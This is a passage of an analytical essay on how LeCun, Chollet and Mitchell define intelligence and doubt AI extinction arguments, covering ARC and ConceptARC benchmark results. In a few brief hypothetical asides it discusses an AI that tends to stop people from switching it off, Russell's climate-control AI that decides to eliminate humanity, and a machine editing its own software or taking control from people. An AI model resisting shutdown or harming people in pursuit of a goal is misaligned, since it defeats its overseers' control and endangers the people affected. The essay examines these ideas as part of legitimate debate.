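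Specialisation would make AI safer if it meant that each machine could do only one thing, and parts of the paper suggest this. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds only proteins to do so better than one that also folds laundry, since training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which has no ability to persuade people. But they also propose combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, and they point out that some broadly capable models already route each query to specialised parts of themselves. A well-coordinated group of specialists is close to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

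Goldfeder and colleagues also observe that humans are very useful without being general, and infer that AI can be powerful without being general. By the same reasoning, a specialised AI could also be dangerous.

### LeCun's forecast of machines that surpass people

In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that machines would without question eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* quotes a post from his years at Meta in which he predicted that AI systems would be more intelligent than humans in every domain humans can handle, "and more". He added that humans would remain the "apex species".

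LeCun has been less consistent about when machines will match human intelligence. In July 2025 he said they might match or surpass people "in pretty much all domains" within the next decade, though it would probably take longer (transcript in Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). In February 2026 he told an audience in India that it might happen in the lifetime of some people there, but possibly not in his own (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). In the same talk he rejected the phrase "AGI" on the grounds that human intelligence is specialised. He also compared future AI to a staff that may be smarter than its manager, just as a professor's students may be smarter than the professor.

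Readers have noticed that this forecast differs little from the idea he rejects. One commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that LeCun's complaint about "AGI" would be reasonable if he simply proposed "human-level AI" instead. Another said, as LeCun would, that surpassing people in every human domain doesn't imply any generality. LeCun and the proponents disagree about the word "general", but both expect machines that outdo people at whatever people can do. The claim that intelligence is specialised therefore can't by itself explain why he thinks the risk of extinction is negligible.

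### What his low estimate of risk rests on

In the July 2025 talk, he gave three other premises: that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, that progress towards it will be gradual, and that engineers will build in objectives and guardrails.

**Language models as a dead end.** LeCun uses language models and calls them useful. He granted at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, that they are superhuman at translation and some coding (*LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal). But he thinks they cannot adequately understand the physical world, keep a persistent memory, reason or plan. At Brown University in April 2026, he said their command of language fools people into thinking the models are smart (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

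LeCun objects both to what language models learn from and to how they answer. He says a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the largest models get from all the public text on the internet. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a fixed amount of computation for each one, so it does no extra computation for a hard question if the answer is a single "yes". This objection has less force against current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so spend more computation on harder questions. LeCun holds that people do most of their thinking in their heads, with an abstract model of the situation, and write it down only for mathematics and perhaps coding.

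Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about errors, citing a formula from LeCun's Harvard lecture:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that each token takes the answer off course, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer stays on course about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 tries. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that checks and corrects its work breaks the second assumption, so the formula cannot show that models are unable to complete long tasks.

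If LeCun is right about language models, proponents who expect them to cause a catastrophe within a few years are wrong. But he expects research to move beyond them, and he advocates an architecture called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), in which a system learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. Similarly, someone about to enter an unfamiliar lecture hall can guess that most of the seats are taken without guessing the texture of the carpet. LeCun wants such systems to plan and to cope with the physical world, and he founded AMI Labs to build them. If the company succeeds, its systems won't have the limitations that make him unworried about language models.

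In his post of 4 July, LeCun (2026) complained that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, let alone learn to drive in a few hours of practice like a teenager. He wrote that no household robot can do what a ten-year-old does when first asked, and that none is nearly as smart as a house cat. He ended: "The G in AGI is nonsense." These examples bear on whether machines have general intelligence yet. They don't show that "general" is an empty word, because a child who can do an unfamiliar chore at the first request is a fair example of what most people mean by it. According to the February paper, by contrast, the child doesn't have general intelligence either.

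**Gradual progress.** LeCun says that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", because intelligence has no single secret to discover. He expects engineers to build something at the level of a rat or a cat first, and to have time to learn how to make it safe. He points out that four or five times in the past seventy years, researchers have wrongly predicted human-level machines within a decade. That record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is little guide to how fast AI would improve once machines could do most AI research themselves. In the India talk he named code and perhaps some mathematics as areas where language models do more than retrieve information. Proponents of an intelligence explosion would look first at those areas, because a machine would need those skills to improve other machines.

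The ladder from rat to cat to human also fits badly with LeCun's view of intelligence. In India he said that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale and that machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks. If so, a machine could be worse than a cat at getting around a kitchen but better than any human at breaking into computers. Engineers who waited for it to reach human level at everything might not notice when it became dangerous.

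**Objectives and guardrails.** LeCun wants to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven systems. People would give such a system an objective and a set of guardrails, and it could only pursue the objective within those guardrails. He calls this "safe by construction", but concedes that choosing or training the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". The story of Midas illustrates the same problem. A system that can only pursue its objective will pursue a badly chosen one too, so its safety then depends on whether the guardrails cover what its designers failed to foresee.

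He expects engineers to manage this as they managed jet engines, which became reliable through decades of refinement. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, replied that aviation is one of the most regulated industries, while AI has hardly any regulation. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already need testing and approval, and that chatbots do not because they can do little harm. The comparison with aircraft also depends on his second premise. Engineers could learn from crashes because each crash did limited damage, and they can learn from AI failures in the same way only if the early failures are small.

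LeCun's latest remarks somewhat weaken this third premise. In October 2026 he told Forlini that recent incidents such as the Hugging Face hack were "totally preventable", but also that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Better engineering might well have prevented the incidents, but his forecast is about what engineers will actually do. If he is right about the labs, some of the companies building the most capable systems are not yet doing that engineering.

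## Chollet's view: intelligence as efficient learning within a situation

Like LeCun, François Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is situational because a brain achieves very little without a body, an environment and a culture that suit it. He objected to the picture of a "brain in jar" that engineers could make ever more intelligent without changing anything around it. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, currently limit their intelligence.

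Chollet imagined a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a movable head, and people need those expectations to learn to control their bodies.

Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He conceded that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too rigid to operate an octopus's body. But he argued that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. They could also write software to learn the controls for them, perhaps with Keras,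 a programming library Chollet created. Yudkowsky denied that he or Bostrom had ever thought a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. Their claim, he said, is that some minds work in many more environments than others, which is why humans, but not octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

This seems right about bodies but less convincing about culture, because the people at the console can already read and talk, and somebody else built the robot. As evidence about culture, Chollet cited feral children, who he said become "effectively animals" and can never acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that the visual part of the brain also develops badly without light, because evolution could count on light, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. He also pointed out that people learn Go from centuries of other people's play, while AlphaGo Zero, a Google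 DeepMind program, taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, without learning from any human games.

A program can generate a practically unlimited number of practice games of Go, but most of life doesn't allow this kind of practice, a difference that became central to Chollet's later work. Today's language models, though, can learn from a large part of what people have written, so the lack of a culture limits them much less than it limits a child alone in the wild.

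### Why skill is not intelligence

Two years after the essay, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tried to turn these ideas into something researchers could measure. He argued that they had been measuring skill at particular tasks when they should have been measuring the ability to learn. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program, however, may play well using a method that is useless for anything else.

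Developers can make a machine skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

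Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge table of situations, with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest one. With enough entries, it could master any video game while understanding nothing beyond those entries. Legg and Hutter, responding to Block's similar table, said they did not care how a system solves its problems, but Chollet does, because for him intelligence is the process that produces a skill. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to its engineer, and says the finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

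### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

weight × expected value of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the range.

- **Skill** is how well the system performs on new situations once it has finished practising.
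- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that neither the practice nor the system's starting state gives away. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system had at the start, also from 0 to 1.
- **Experience** is the relevant, new information the system receives while practising, divided by the length of the solution. Information it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.
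- **Weight** is how much the person doing the measuring values skill at that task.

"Expected" means the formula averages over the different courses of practice a system might go through, so a system that learns a task only sometimes gets less credit for it. Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar term. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point is "true" at −0.1, and the rule gets it wrong. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, although that program takes longer to write down. The simplest rule for the past may leave out something the future requires, and the more a solution has to differ from that rule, the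 higher the difficulty. (Chollet's wording at one point describes this as the share of the solution that practice *explains*, but his formula computes the share it leaves unexplained.)

The following made-up case compares two learners that reach the same skill on one task and a program into which an engineer has written the answer. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and the weight is 1.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
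|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Pre-written program | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner needs 400 bits of relevant information, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The slow learner needs 1,400 bits, more than the whole solution contains, because it has to meet the same facts several times before it absorbs them. This makes it a third as intelligent as the fast learner on this task. The pre-written program plays just as well but scores zero because it had nothing to learn.

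Most people would hesitate to say that skill-acquisition efficiency is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, raises doubts about whether such a broad idea can be reduced to it, though it is hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not mind, since he says he isn't offering the "one true" definition, only one that gives researchers something useful to aim at.

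### How it compares with Legg and Hutter

Chollet starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He takes "achieving goals" to be about skill and "a wide range of environments" to be about adapting to unfamiliar tasks. He keeps adaptation as the meaning of intelligence and treats skill as its product. Like theirs, his measure relies on the lengths of shortest programs, combines results from many tasks, and depends on how much weight each task gets. Neither measure can be calculated exactly, and Chollet hopes only for a usable approximation.

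Legg and Hutter would rank an agent highly if its makers had given it a good response to every simple environment in advance, because it would collect the rewards. Chollet would rank the same agent very low. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, but it doesn't account for how much the agent knew at the beginning.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks count. They wanted one scale for every possible agent, and he thinks no such scale makes sense. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, but no amount of fitness would let them function on the surface of Venus. Minds are similarly limited. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer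 could follow. Chollet therefore recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that people can learn. The situational idea survives in the 2019 paper as the claim that a measure of intelligence always refers to some range of tasks and some starting knowledge.

A proponent could accept nearly everything in the paper. Chollet writes that there is no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound for machines, and that engineers may build systems that learn better than people or over a wider range.

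But learning efficiency is a poor guide to danger if a machine can practise the dangerous skill. The slow learner in the table ends up just as capable as the fast one. Efficiency matters more for tasks that nobody can rehearse. Taking control away from people who are trying to prevent it might be one of these, since the opponents react and the situation has never occurred before. Neither definition determines how much of that task a machine could practise in parts, which is a factual question.

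### The ARC puzzles

To put the measure into practice, Chollet published 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows, on average, about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares. Within a puzzle, the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then sees a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second one exactly. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern.

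The puzzles are designed to hold the bottom half of the formula steady. They require no language or school knowledge, only what psychologists think people know at birth or soon after: that objects persist and hold together and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. There are few examples to learn from, and each puzzle is different. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. He had in mind ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved one kind of intelligence-test question because its programmer had worked out the method and written it in.

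ARC's score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill rather than calculating Chollet's formula. The score is evidence of intelligence in his sense only as long as nobody has found a way to raise it through built-in knowledge of the puzzles or large amounts of training data.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, replaces the grids with small turn-based games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The score for a completed level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the model's, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human benchmark took 10 gets 1% for that level. Models scored under 1% in March, but they may have completed a larger share of the levels, because the score also penalizes extra actions.

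The human score of 100% describes what players achieved collectively, and a typical player might well get stuck somewhere. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people independently beat each game, and the testers dropped or revised games that proved too difficult.

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
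| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best models | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |
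| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. It had reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1, so a modest change in the puzzles undid most of its success. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's strongest public model and the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Mowshowitz reports its other scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

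### What the scores show on Chollet's own terms

Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, a summary of an interview with Chollet, reports that he attributes the rise on ARC-AGI-2 to loops of reinforcement learning after the main training, in which a model practises and is rewarded for right answers. If the practice material was close enough to the test, developers had found a way to raise the score without more efficient learning, and 95.8% is weaker evidence of such learning than it looks.

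It would be too quick to dismiss every result in this way, because Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task against a model, however much training it has had. He says the measure hardly penalises a large system for knowledge it doesn't need. Reading millions of web pages about cookery, for example, gives a model no advantage on ARC-AGI-3. To judge a result, we need to know how much the model's training taught it about games of this kind, and outsiders can't easily tell.

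ARC-AGI-3 allows one direct comparison between people and models, because it records how many actions a player takes to work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the September model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This is much closer to what Chollet asked for in 2019 than a high score at Dota 2, because the model learned from little experience inside the game. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, so prior learning alone can't disqualify the model.

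GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000 and its best adapted run about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity on one game. The model was cheaper to run at its highest reasoning setting than at the medium one because it finished the games in fewer moves. Chollet's main formula leaves out computation and energy, though in 2019 he mentioned them as further kinds of efficiency that someone might want to add. A critic who calls the result brute force because of its cost is therefore using a different definition of intelligence from his.

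The gap between the two setups comes mainly from memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move, except for a few notes, would also play worse. So the adapted score may fairly represent what the whole system can do, but it isn't comparable to another company's standard score. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard setup.

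ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change but doesn't claim that it is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, have fixed rules and come to a definite end. Real tasks are often not like this, and the difference shows in ordinary use. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. A model that can discover the aim of an unexplained game but still misreads a request has learned efficiently over one range of tasks and much less well over another, which is roughly what we would expect from Chollet's account of intelligence.

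### How Chollet's view has changed

In 2017 Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and gave the no free lunch theorem as one reason. By 2019 he described general intelligence as a matter of degree, and was impressed by how far people's abilities extend beyond the problems that shaped them. He now works towards AGI. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his research lab, NDEA, which aims to build systems that solve new problems by writing programs and adding reusable pieces to a growing library.

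Chollet's opinion of mainstream AI has changed more recently. In 2019 he compared deep-learning systems to a look-up table, although he left open that later methods might generalise better. His complaint that OpenAI had set back AGI, which Afifi-Sabet repeated in October 2026, dates from 2024 and is poor evidence of what he thinks now. In January 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his weblog, Chollet wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has at least some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He added that the test was the simplest he could design and that passing it showed little else. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining, in which models learn to predict huge amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization".

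After the September results, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The new score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 was a large jump from the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model and the 30.2% scored by Claude Opus 5. Chollet's remark about pretraining can still hold if the gains came from reasoning and from training after the pretraining stage. But he changed his forecast because of a test he had designed to be hard to game.

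These statements are about how soon AGI will arrive. In them, Chollet doesn't discuss extinction or withdraw his 2017 essay's case against an intelligence explosion, although ARC Prize is now looking for ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. He could consistently expect AGI soon and no explosion after it, because a machine that learns as efficiently as a person may still have to wait for experiments, hardware and other people. The earlier date still matters to proponents because it leaves less time to find out whether he is right about an explosion.

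## Mitchell's view: intelligence includes understanding and common sense

Melanie Mitchell has studied abstraction and analogy in people and machines for about four decades. While Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a skill, Mitchell also considers whether the system understands the concept behind it. She doubts that anything could be generally intelligent without common sense and values. If she is right, a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would also have enough sense not to destroy it just to calculate more digits of pi.

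### The four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames four fallacies about intelligence for the confident predictions that AI researchers keep making and getting wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines could do any human work within twenty years. In 2015 a newspaper predicted that self-driving cars would make its readers permanent passengers from 2020.

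One mistake Mitchell describes is treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. People said this about Deep Blue, and later about the language model GPT-3. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A proponent who infers from a series of record-breaking results that superintelligence must be close may be making this mistake. Legg and Hutter would agree with her about Deep Blue, which scores very low on their measure. The argument is harder to apply to language models, because a single model now translates, writes programs and solves unfamiliar puzzles, and Mitchell offers no way to tell which advances are steps towards general intelligence.

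People also assume that the tasks they find easy or hard are the same ones that are easy or hard for machines. Moravec's paradox, which LeCun and his co-authors also cite, is that the opposite is often true. Google DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking. A machine's record at Go or mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will soon surpass people at everything. But the extinction argument may not need a machine that does, because one that is very bad at charades could still do great harm.

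Mitchell also criticizes the words people use to describe AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He proposed something close to the substitution test, telling them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in talk of machines that "read", "learn" and have "goals", and in the names of tests. By 2021 machines had beaten people on tests of "reading comprehension", but many such tests contain statistical patterns that give away the answers.

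Proponents use many of these words. A proponent who says that an AI "wants" to survive should be able to restate the claim as a description of what the system does. This is often possible. For example, the claim could be that the system tends to stop people from switching it off, which is worrying whether or not it wants anything. Experiments can test whether a given system behaves this way.

The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a fast enough computer could be intelligent without a body. Mitchell quotes an estimate that 10^15 calculations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. She counters with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. For example, our abstract concepts seem to draw on physical experience, as when we call a welcome "warm". If the theory is right, nobody can predict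 superintelligence from computing power alone. But the evidence comes from people, who all have bodies, so it can't show that a machine needs one.

### Goals, values and intelligence

Mitchell objects to the orthogonality thesis because she thinks emotions and social life are among the things that make human intelligence possible. In her New York Times article *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) discusses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Bostrom's superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in social skills and general wisdom too. Mitchell finds it strange that such a machine would lack the common sense to see what is wrong with its plan.

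Mitchell thinks proponents imagine a mind with human flexibility and a computer's speed and precision, but no human weaknesses. In people, she argues, intelligence forms one system with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and some apparent weaknesses may be part of what makes people intelligent. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals by living in human society, which would also give it values that restrain it. She thinks engineers could not simply insert a goal, though she admits she can't prove her view.

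In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an article in Science, Mitchell (2024) contrasts two conceptions of intelligence. AI researchers often describe it as an individual agent's ability to get as much reward as it can, as Legg and Hutter do. According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists see it as a complicated mixture of general and specialised abilities, suited to a particular way of life, that nobody could increase or decrease as a single quantity. People's goals come from innate needs and from the society around them. As people become more intelligent, they better understand others' intentions and the consequences of their own actions, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly.

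Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Mitchell writes that the ability to understand, work with and learn from other people probably contributes more to someone's success than "optimization power". But Yudkowsky measures optimization power by results, however the agent achieves them, so a talent for cooperation would be one source of it.

"Common sense" also has two meanings. It can mean knowing that people who want less carbon dioxide also want to stay alive, or it can mean caring about that. A proponent can readily grant that a superintelligent machine would know it. Mitchell's objection holds only if the machine would also care, and her evidence is that knowing and caring go together in humans, who evolved to live in groups. This is a reason to doubt that the two can easily be separated, but engineering a machine is very different from human evolution. Mitchell and Russell have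 debated on a podcast whether such a machine would reject a destructive goal.

Mitchell uses the same picture of the mind to argue against the intelligence explosion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons perform elaborate calculations all the time, yet nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell infers that an intelligent machine probably couldn't easily access its own software either, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains. This seems to be the weakest part of her case, because a machine's software, unlike a brain, is a file, and the machine could edit a copy as an engineer would. In one of Mitchell's later experiments, the AI models could write and run Python programs, so they could add fast without any insight into their own workings.

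### What understanding means, and how to test for it

Mitchell explains understanding and common sense without giving a formula for either. In 2021 she described common sense as vast knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations and predict what will happen next. It rests on what infants already know about space, time, causes, objects and other agents. It also requires the ability to form general concepts from particular cases and to draw analogies with past experience. A machine lacks understanding, in her sense, if it has learned a shortcut that gives right answers for the wrong reasons and fails when the situation changes. A machine that understands the concept "inside" can use it wherever it applies.

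Puzzles like those in ARC can test whether a program understands a concept. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Mitchell and Victor Odouard examined a program that had come second in an ARC competition and solved 19% of the original test. It had solved one puzzle by choosing the colour of the topmost stripe and another by moving every object to a red boundary. They then wrote new puzzles about the same ideas. The program solved 29% of the puzzles about top and bottom but only 8% of those about boundaries, so its success on the original boundary puzzle was poor evidence that it had the concept.

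Mitchell, Odouard and Arseny Moskvichev turned this method into a full test in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each that were meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 in all. In 2023 people did much better than any program, but that result no longer holds.

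*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, reports how three newer models did on the test. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and compared it with the one the puzzle's designers intended. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels, and Gemini got the test grid wrong.

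The table gives results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs.

| Solver | Grids correct | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the code numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. When o3 also had to work from pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so its score understated what it had grasped. Mitchell and her co-authors accept this and conclude that a score alone can overstate or understate what a model has grasped.

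A later experiment comes closer to Mitchell's idea of understanding. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 published ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and tested each rule in five further ways. A model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a pair of its own
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from the second grid to the first.

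Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. They passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

Beger and colleagues point out that part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each test independently would pass all five only 59% of the time. But models' answers were also often inconsistent with their programs. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another test on the same rule wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only about a fifth of the time.

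A person who did this would seem not to understand the rule. But each test began a fresh session, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different one. Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with one test repeated five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller share from trouble using a rule in new ways. Nobody has measured how many people would pass all five tests, and the models tested are older than those that now lead on ARC-AGI-3.

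*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a related paper that Beger and Yi also worked on, suggests that models can form general ideas without sharing ours or applying them reliably. The researchers produced 1,600 new puzzles on Mitchell's 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle, and tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but it got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Puzzles that involved moving an object had similar internal representations in the models, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The same was true of puzzles that involved recolouring or removing an object. The models grouped the puzzles mainly by such operations and much less by concepts like "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues take this as evidence of stable abstractions, though not the ones Mitchell's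 team had in mind.

### What Mitchell says about recent models

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, Mitchell said she would never have dreamed that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. Her interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, asked about an AI that had solved an old problem of Paul Erdős's by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell said she considers that creative, and that she would want to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it recognised the right one.

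Five years earlier, Mitchell had told Strogatz that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to a new domain. Her example was a program that played an Atari game superbly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Now she is unsure how to apply the idea of transfer to a model that has been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics. It is hard to tell which situations are new to a model if nobody knows what it has seen. Her uncertainty is a considerable concession, because she had treated the ability to use an idea in a new situation as the main sign of understanding.

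In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell also took a softer view on whether intelligence needs a body. She said she was agnostic, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. She still held that large language models lack the kind of world model that people use to deal with new situations. She also objected, as she had in 2021, to describing AI systems with words like devious or "scheming".

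Mitchell wants controlled experiments in place of such words. Her standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse had been reading people's faces, because it failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell compares this to an AI system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

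Mitchell also worries about control. In the March interview, she praised the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who feared decades ago that people would trust machines too much and hand over control to them in harmful ways. Proponents mostly fear a machine capable enough to take control. Weizenbaum's fear applies even to a machine that understands very little. Mitchell's experiments give his fear some support, since they show that high scores can hide the odd rules a machine used to get them.

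### How the three skeptics differ

Mitchell agrees with LeCun and Chollet on some points, though the three do not all mean the same thing by intelligence. She told Riley that she agrees with LeCun that people are often not very general, and she attributes what generality they have more to society than to individual brains, much as Chollet did in 2017.

| | LeCun | Chollet | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
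| What intelligence is | Specialised abilities, including fast learning of new tasks | Efficiency at acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks | An integrated set of abilities that includes understanding and common sense |
| Can it come apart from goals and values? | Yes | His measure leaves this open | Probably not, if the intelligence is general |
| Step of the extinction argument most in dispute | Loss of control | Intelligence explosion | Orthogonality thesis |

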